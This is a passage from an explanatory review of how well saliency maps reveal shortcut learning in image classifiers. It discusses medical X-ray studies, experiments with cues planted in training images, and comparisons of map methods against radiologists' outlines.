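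The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The remaining two groups both had the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

The method also revealed a fault in the network. The network needs square inputs, so the team had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this added bands of plain blue, and one group of aeroplane maps was bright on those bands. People had missed the fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

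Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by filling the space in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue bands lowered it much less than bands of a random colour. In pictures without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so the bands were only a partial shortcut.

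This check was badly needed because the network's maps came from the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1, one of the settings whose maps hardly depended on the class when Sixt and colleagues tested them. The same weakness affects another of the team's conclusions. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, which might mean that both use the hurdles. The maps highlighted the hurdles only for the Fisher vector classifier. For the network, they highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, so the team concluded that the network ignores the hurdles. This may well be right, but erasing the hurdles and checking whether the network's output changes would give much better evidence.

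### Markers on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied whether pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

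A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The score for the mixture can be higher than the score for either hospital because the AUC compares random pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. In nearly three quarters of the pairs from the mixture, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank the pair correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

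Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They made 7 × 7 class activation maps for 100 of the NIH images. The corners contributed most to the prediction, and in individual images the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place next to the patient to mark left or right.

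The token is only part of the cue. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% probability. The token stands out in the maps of single images only because the team subtracted the other hospitals' scores and the average over the image. Someone who saw only those maps might crop out the token, but the network would still recognise the hospital from the rest of the picture.

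These maps also explain the network that names the hospital, not the one that detects pneumonia. The evidence about the pneumonia classifier comes from changing its training data. Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed in how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
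|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did at the two hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier used the hospital, and showing this did not require a saliency map.

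Maps played a larger part in the study of COVID-19 classifiers by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early classifiers learned from data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on such data, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, as did a network trained on the Valencia data, although its positive and negative images came from the same region.

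The researchers made maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted left-right markers, arrows from a published figure, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The arrows are clearly a shortcut, but the diaphragm is harder to judge. Radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19, and the network may have used it to tell how the patient was positioned. The map does not show what about the diaphragm mattered.

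The team also trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The model changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. It learned from the two sets of X-rays and not from the classifier, so its changes show how the sets differ. But the classifier reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, so the changes must include cues it used.

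The most direct evidence comes from editing the X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. They also made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, and nearly all of these changed the odds far less. The test used only one pair of images, so it shows that a marker can have a huge effect, but not how large the effect usually is.

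In another X-ray, the team moved the patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so a doctor who looked at the original map would not have learned that their position mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such classifiers. They make a good argument that testing at a new hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For instance, networks can recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they were not trained on, which would help a COVID-19 classifier wherever the disease is more common in one sex. Still, the maps in their study only identified possible shortcuts, and the researchers had to edit images to find out which ones affected the predictions.

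### When the cue is the whole picture

Zech and colleagues also found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error in 6,254 X-rays. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The team learned how the network told the departments apart only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

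A person can easily spot a reversed image, but a map can't highlight the reversal because it has no location. Sharpness, contrast and the colour balance of a skin photograph have no location either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one such property. If one of these networks can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, the property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither was in three collections put together by medical professionals. The test shows which shortcuts are available in a dataset, but showing that a particular classifier uses them takes a further test.

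In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained simple models on features that a convolutional network had extracted from 17,587 hip X-rays. The models could predict all 20 properties tested, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00), its manufacturer (0.98) and whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority (0.79). They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

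Most of these properties are also associated with fractures, so the fracture classifier might have used them. To find out, the team kept the same 207 X-rays with fractures and compared them with different selections of X-rays without fractures:

| How the team chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
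| Also similar in scanner and other hospital details | 0.52 |

If Badgeley and colleagues' classifier had recognised the fractures themselves, it should still have done so when the comparison patients were similar and had been imaged on the same scanners, but it did no better than chance. Matching can also make the task harder for a classifier that does recognise fractures, because the comparison patients are older and frailer. However, a fracture classifier from Adelaide kept its AUC of 0.99 in a matched comparison, though the patients were matched on fewer details. It first zoomed in on the hip joint and used much sharper images, whereas Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk theirs to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have left few fractures visible.

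Badgeley and colleagues did not base any of this on heat maps, so the study is not a case of maps failing. But the scanner was the largest source of variation between the images, and if its traces extend across the whole image, they are in the hip too. A map that highlights the hip would then not rule out this shortcut.

### Adding one disease and watching the others

Recent audits start by editing the image. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool called *RoentMod* that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written request and is meant to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six diseases, the tool added the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. The team dropped two others, emphysema and small nodules, because those edits were less reliable.

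Researchers started with X-rays without any findings, added one disease at a time and ran four existing classifiers on the results. They measured how far each prediction rose in the ranking of that classifier's usual predictions. A hernia score that goes from the 50th to the 80th percentile, for example, has risen 30 points. In all four classifiers, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. Ark+, a large model trained on many datasets, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points. In another large model, ELIXR-B, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

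Not all of this is a shortcut. When prompted to add fluid in the lungs, RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases. This makes medical sense, and a classifier that then reports an enlarged heart is correct. But RoentMod also enlarged the heart, unprompted, in 35% to 50% of the images for other diseases. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may include changes that a classifier can detect but people can't see. Testing edits that add no disease would help show how much the editing itself changes the predictions. Even so, there is no obvious medical reason for fluid in the lungs to raise the score for a hernia.

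For one of the classifiers, the team compared saliency maps from before and after each edit. When an edit raised the classifier's score for a disease that was not there, the new highlighting was on the disease the team had added, not where the predicted one would normally appear. The edit had already shown that the prediction depended on the added disease, and the map supported this.

The team then trained a new classifier on both real and edited X-rays, which removed most of the effect. Its AUC for hernias on the NIH data was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a comparable classifier trained only on real images. But each edited image contained only one added disease, and the new classifier tended to overcorrect, scoring one disease too low when another was present.

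### The shortcuts nobody reports

In these studies, the maps revealed cues that a person can point to, such as a tag, a band of sky or a metal token. In the convincing cases, researchers also changed the picture or the training data and saw the predictions change. When the cue was the overall look of the image, researchers found it by other methods.

The published cases don't show how often maps miss a shortcut, because the misses rarely become known. When a map has a bright spot in an empty corner, people get suspicious, investigate and publish. If a classifier relies on traces the scanner leaves in the lung region of the image, its map highlights the lungs and there seems to be nothing to investigate. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* presents Grad-CAM maps of three slices as evidence that its model attends to "relevant locations of the image". The model may be sound,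 but a model with a scanner shortcut could produce similar maps.

In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that relevance maps for their COVID-19 classifier matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but their tests also revealed a bias in the data.

Such tests need images from other hospitals, or at least records of the machines and patients, which are often missing. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 151 AI products for medical imaging cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration by November 2021. Validation at several named institutions was reported for only 34% of them, and details of the machines for only 5%. For most of these products, an outsider could not repeat the comparison that exposed the hip-fracture classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

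## Experiments with cues planted in the training images

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite this demonstration as one reason people expect methods like LIME to expose shortcuts. But a single success doesn't show how often a map would miss the snow, or would highlight it for a classifier that ignores it.

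Experimenters can plant a cue in the training images to measure how often a method misses a cue the model uses and how often it highlights one the model doesn't use. They might add a text tag to the images of one class, check that the trained model depends on the tag, and then see whether its saliency maps highlight it. They also need to test a model that doesn't depend on the tag, because a method that highlights the tag for every model can't show which models depend on it.

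### Making sure that the model depends on the cue

A model may not use a cue planted in its training images. If every dog picture in the training data has a tag, a network may still learn to recognise dogs and ignore the tag, and a map that doesn't highlight the tag would then be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment that used pictures of dogs and birds on different backgrounds and counted a map as correct only if it highlighted the background. A model they trained on the same pictures was accurate when it saw only the background, but also when it saw only the animal, so it was unclear which of the two a correct map should highlight.

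Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scrambling the labels. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, kept each label with probability r and swapped it otherwise. Then they added a cue to every picture whose new label was "positive". With r = 0.5, the birds carry no information about the label, so a model that ignores the cue can't be right more than half the time on average, and one that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the cue. For other values of r, the limit without the cue is the larger of r and 1 − r.

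Adebayo and colleagues kept the original labels and tested the trained models instead. The models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of development, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog images into ten breeds. The researchers planted one cue in a single class, such as children before puberty. The cue was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

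To check whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class. They added the cue and measured the fraction of these images that the model now assigned to that class, called the spurious score. Only the cue changed, so this directly tests whether the model uses it. If adding a tag moved 90 out of 100 hand X-rays into "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

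### When the experimenters know where to look

Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For a known cue, they measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between each map and an ideal map that is bright on the cue and dark everywhere else. They call values between 0.5 and 0.7 moderate and those above 0.75 high. By this standard, the maps did reasonably well with the text tag. On the hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81.

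These scores mean little unless a normal model's maps score much lower. The team therefore added the tag to images, computed the normal model's maps for them and compared those with the same ideal map:

| Task and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
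| Knees, model relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal model | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The gaps are small. For the dogs, the plain gradient even resembled the ideal map more when the model ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in every row, including the rows where a high score is an error. This is expected of a method that roughly redraws the picture.

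A further measure, for false alarms, compares the two models' maps for the same tagged image. The similarity was between 0.45 and 0.73 across the three tasks, so someone who saw the tag light up would have had trouble telling which model had produced the map. A score below 0.1 still allows the tag some influence on a normal model, so a little brightness on the tag may be justified, but it is hard to see why the tag should be almost as bright as it is for a model that the tag controls.

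In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got more mixed results with other methods. Their classifiers detected enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and the planted cues imitated faults found in real scans: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, and a slanted edge that hides the lower part of the image. They added the cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. For each map, they took the brightest 10% of pixels and measured how much of the cue those pixels covered. They also compared the maps for the same X-ray with and without the cue, which should differ if the cue changed the prediction.

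SHAP did best among the post-hoc methods. It found the tag extremely well but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because it hides whole superpixels, and a superpixel can cover all of a small tag but not all of a long thin line. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did poorly. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable from the start, gave the most balanced results. It produces a map for each disease, then computes its prediction from that map with a simple formula. It was the only method that marked the bright lines clearly enough for people to make out.

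Guided backpropagation performs best at finding a known tag in one study and poorly in the other. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because the method tends to trace outlines, which cover few of a tag's pixels, and Sun and colleagues count covered pixels. They also report that guided backpropagation highlighted the cue about equally whether or not the training data contained it, which agrees with the false alarms above. But they scored only images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the cue. If a tag flips the prediction of a model trained on clean X-rays, a map that highlights the tag is not wrong.

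### Cues that are hard to see

Maps did much worse with the blurred background than with the tag. On the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. For the blur, it was no higher than 0.31 on the knees and 0.35 on the dogs. The models relied on the blur as heavily as on the tag, since they had to pass the same test for both.

Zhou and colleagues tested five kinds of cue on their birds: a watermark, blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue and random noise. They trained 100 models with scrambled labels, and 70 of these reached an accuracy above 95%. For those, they computed how much of a map's total brightness fell within the region where the cue appears:

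Attr% = Σ |s_i| over the cue's region / Σ |s_i| over the whole picture

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. Since only the cue predicts the label, they argue that the result should be close to 100%. None of the five methods they tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69%, but the cue's region covered 40% of the picture on average, so a map with random values would have scored 40%.

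I think 100% is too strict for some of these cues. A network may detect that one part of a photograph is brighter than it should be by comparing it with the rest of the photograph, which then serves as a suppressor variable. In that case, a saliency map would be correct to highlight some pixels outside the cue's region. The argument from scrambled labels proves that the model needs the cue's region, but it doesn't prove that the model uses nothing else.

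Other results don't depend on reaching 100%. As a model becomes more accurate in training, it must be relying more on the cue, so the share of brightness on the cue should rise. This happened consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. The team also varied how visible each cue was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. Again, the only consistent trend was that SHAP marked the watermark more strongly when it was easier to see. SHAP therefore helps least with small watermarks, where people need it most, because they can spot large ones without a map.

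If a watermark appears on every positive picture, a model can learn to classify a picture as negative because the spot where the watermark would be is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count that spot as part of the cue's region in every picture. The maps also highlighted watermarks that were present better than they highlighted these empty spots. LIME, for instance, can grey out a watermark to test its effect, but it can't add one.

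They recommend that before using an explanation method on a real model, developers train a model that is certain to use a known cue and check that the method highlights it. This test takes little effort, but a method that passes it with a watermark may still miss blur.

### When nobody knows what to look for

So far, the experimenters knew the cue and chose images that contained it. An engineer who receives a finished model may neither know the cue nor have images that contain it. For this situation, Adebayo and colleagues' "cause for concern" measure uses images without the cue to compare the maps of a model that relies on it with those of a normal model. If the maps are very similar, they would not alert the engineer to the model's reliance on the cue.

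For the tag, the similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other three methods, which is weak by the team's own scale. So the maps did differ, although the team concludes that the methods can't reveal an unknown cue. We can't tell from these numbers whether that conclusion is right, because gradient maps are noisy, and two normal models with different random starting weights might also have quite different ones. The engineer also has only one model, so she can't make the comparison.

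In a study with 200 people, participants judged a dog breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

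SmoothGrad was the only saliency method among these. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs a set of example images that share a property, such as a text tag. It finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates those images from others, and measures how sensitive the class score is to moving in that direction. The remaining method lists the training images that had the most influence on a prediction. The median ratings were:

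| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model relies on a cue, no warning | Model relies on a cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants conclusively rejected the faulty models only when they had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV has an advantage here because it needs examples of the cue, which someone must already suspect in order to collect them.

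The SmoothGrad maps may have been of some use. Participants who saw them gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the median was the same with or without the warning. Participants seem to have become slightly more doubtful without finding enough in the maps to reject a model.

To confirm that a model relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class linked to it. This is useful for testing a suspicion, but it doesn't explain how to identify a cue to suspect.

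### Information in the maps that people can't see

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo and colleagues' measures can't tell a good method from a worthless one. They tested the measures on made-up heat maps for a simple task with drawn hearts and ovals. One set of maps was ideal, highlighting a planted stripe whenever the model used it, and the other was pure noise. On the measure for a known cue, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. On the other two measures, the two sets differed by less than 0.01.

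Their replacement is to train a second classifier, which looks at a map and predicts whether the model behind it relies on the cue. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the maps of the remaining 30. Its accuracy is the method's score, so 0.5 means that the maps contain nothing that helps. The noise got 0.51 and the ideal maps got 0.82. (The ideal maps fall short of 1 because the two kinds of model have identical ideal maps for pictures that neither contain the stripe nor belong to its class.)

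Cardozo and colleagues then scored integrated gradients on two collections of computer-drawn shapes. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture:

| Cue | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.99 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the accuracy was at least 0.98 even for pictures that lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in these maps that would let a person detect the fault, but they did not test this with users. They conclude that maps contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts and that researchers should find ways to extract it.

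This is a fair correction to the claim that the maps show nothing, but calling the cue "unknown" is an overstatement. The second classifier learned from labelled maps of 140 models, half of which relied on the exact cue it had to detect. An engineer who has only one model and doesn't know the cue could not train such a classifier.

It is also uncertain what the second classifier detected, because the models that relied on the cue were trained on altered pictures and the others on clean ones. Training on noisy pictures might, for example, make a network's gradients smoother everywhere, and the classifier could then succeed by recognising the type of training data. Ruling this out would require models trained on pictures that contained the cue just as often, but in which it did not help predict the label.

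### Highlighted because it stands out

Clark and colleagues included such models in their experiment of February 2026. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a light, translucent watermark with a logo and some text. They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so by itself it told the network nothing about the animal. In the third, no picture had it. The AUCs show that the networks learned what one would expect:

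| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermark linked to dogs | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer linked to dogs. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three tests.

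Clark and colleagues then prepared every test picture with and without the watermark and computed maps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a faster, gradient-based relative of SHAP) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided each map's average brightness on the watermark's pixels by its average brightness over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the average importance.

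If the maps showed what the networks had learned, this value should be much higher for the networks that relied on the watermark than for the balanced ones. With integrated gradients and pictures of cats, it was 1.89 for the networks that relied on the watermark and 1.72 for the balanced ones. It was highest, at 2.44, for the networks that had never seen a watermark. Without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 1.03 and 1.17. An edge detector, which involves no network, gave the watermark 1.79.

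Across the five methods, whether a test picture had the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the watermark's importance. Whether the network had trained with linked or balanced watermarks explained at most 3%. Including networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, but mainly because the maps for those networks highlighted the watermark most. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly show what stands out in the picture. They call for re-examining earlier success stories, including the copyright tag on the horse pictures. The edits to those pictures still prove that the classifier used the tag, but not that the maps highlighted it for that reason.

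The 3% somewhat overstates the failure because it includes the pictures without a watermark, and the difference between pictures with and without one is far larger than any other. For the watermarked pictures alone, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors gives about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for the αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Both are still poor. Someone guessing from the watermark's importance under integrated gradients whether a network relied on it would be right about 64% of the time, even with scores averaged over five networks.

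### Brightness, signs and the choice of methods

A follow-up test shows that some of the effect comes from how brightness is stored as numbers. Clark and colleagues inverted the numbers in the same pictures, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and trained new networks, which were as accurate as the earlier ones. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients, except for the networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change.

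All three methods multiply by the pixel values in some way. The watermark is light, so its pixels had high values under the usual encoding and low values under the inverted one. The black ball on a white background raised the same problem, and a different baseline would change the result. Deconvolution and the αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark after the inversion, which suggests that they respond to its edges. Sixt and colleagues had found that both methods depend very little on a network's later layers.

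Each of the five methods had a known weakness that could produce this result. The study did not test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME, and it used one simple type of network. It is strong evidence against the methods it tested, some of which are very popular, but not against saliency maps in general.

Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before measuring importance. Suppose four pixels of the watermark have attributions of 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one network and 2, −2, 2 and −2 in another. The absolute values of both sets add up to 8. With the signs, the sums are 8 and 0, so the watermark as a whole counts towards "dog" only in the first network. A network that relies on the watermark might look like the first, and a balanced network like the second. Many programs discard the signs, so the test is realistic, but maps with signs could have separated the networks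 better.

A watermark can also affect a network that never saw one in training. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on the balanced ones, so the watermark disturbed their predictions, and some of the importance it received was justified. The best way to judge a map would be to check whether it gives the watermark more importance when adding the watermark changes the network's score more.

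The team's other experiment used lightness, a property that has no location in an image. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation instead of its red, green and blue values, so that a map could assign importance to lightness itself. In the version of the data that linked lightness to the class, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer linked to the class.

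An unusually dark picture is as informative to such a network as an unusually light one, so lightness should be important in both. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The exception, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and light pictures if the network had learned the link, and otherwise showed no noticeable difference. It is odd that the method with the weakest theoretical case got this right, and I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

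### A white square in the corner

A small demonstration in Birchfield's textbook, which an AI model wrote from his course notes, gives a more favourable result. One convolutional network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 photographs of each. A second network learned from the same photographs, but with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels added to the top left corner of every car photograph. The second network classified 98% of test pictures correctly when the car pictures had the square and 63% when they did not. The square made little difference to the first network, which classified 83.5% correctly with it and 86.5% without it.

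The test was whether the brightest point of a map fell inside the square's 25 pixels:

| Network and test pictures | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square, tested with it | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square, tested with it | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square, tested without it | 56% | 92% |

Here the maps separate the two networks almost perfectly. In the network that had not learned to use the white square, the brightest point never fell on it, even though a white square in a photograph stands out at least as much as a translucent watermark. In Clark and colleagues' study, by contrast, the networks trained without watermarks highlighted the watermark most.

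Several differences could explain this. Birchfield's demonstration used the two methods that did better in the randomisation tests, and neither multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The square was also a perfect clue in training, while the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Finally, the measures differed. One was the brightest point of a map and the other was the average over an area, and a watermark can have twice the usual importance without containing the brightest point.

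Grad-CAM scored 92% on pictures without the square, even though Zhou and colleagues had found that maps are poor at conveying that a cue is missing. Grad-CAM would have given an engineer a warning even if none of her test pictures contained the square.

The demonstration compares only two small networks, and neither was trained on images where the square appeared independently of the class. It therefore can't show whether the maps respond to a cue because the network uses it or merely because it appeared in training. Training a third network with the square on a random half of the cats and a random half of the cars would answer that.

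## Studies with radiologists and other users

Hospitals can't plant cues in the classifiers they already use, so researchers have judged saliency maps of medical scans in two other ways. Some compare the maps with marks that radiologists drew around the disease. Others give the maps to people and measure whether their decisions improve.

### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and Matthew Lungren led a large comparison of the first kind in 2022. Harvard Medical School based its warning that heat maps may not be ready for clinical use on this study. The team's networks detected ten findings in chest X-rays, from an enlarged heart to support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others then outlined them independently to provide a human benchmark.

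The team measured intersection over union (IoU) and hit rate. IoU is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. For the benchmark, the radiologists picked the single most representative point.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, which included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, but its IoU was on average 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The gaps were widest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate. The network detected support devices very accurately, with an AUC of 0.969, but the saliency map's brightest point fell on a device in only 36% of the images, compared with over 90% for the radiologists.

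Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), and more than twice as high for consolidation. The higher IoU probably reflects how little radiologists agree on where such findings end. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than theirs for any finding.

The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes this likely. If a nodule covers 4 square centimetres and the map highlights a patch of 25 square centimetres around it, the IoU is only 4/25, or 0.16, even though the patch is in the right place. The hit rate only requires the brightest point to land on the nodule, but it was also poor for lung lesions.

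Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight saliency methods against networks trained to locate disease. They used two collections of X-rays, one with collapsed lungs and the other with pneumonia. Their measure treats each pixel's brightness in the map as a prediction that the pixel is diseased. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the radiologists' marks, and recall is the share of marked pixels that the map highlights. Lowering the threshold for "highlighted" raises recall but usually lowers precision. The measure is the area under the curve that relates the two, which is 1 for a perfect map.

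They also tested the average of all the radiologists' marks in the training and validation data, a picture that uses no network and is the same for every patient.

| What marked the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the radiologists' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

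Seven of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM, did no better than the average picture, a fixed guess about where the disease usually is. The exception was XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image.

The comparison with the specialised networks is uneven because those networks learned from marked images, while the classifiers had only labels. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps were not designed to outline disease, but they made the comparison because clinical researchers use the maps that way. They recommend training a network on marked images if the goal is to locate something.

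They also checked whether two separately trained copies of the same network give similar maps. On the pneumonia images, the structural similarity was 0.84 for XRAI and 0.27 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.80 for the specialised networks. Between two different types of network, XRAI fell to 0.75 and SmoothGrad to 0.18. Similarity is not necessarily a sign of a good method, because the average picture would score 1, and low values may occur because the two networks learned to use different features.

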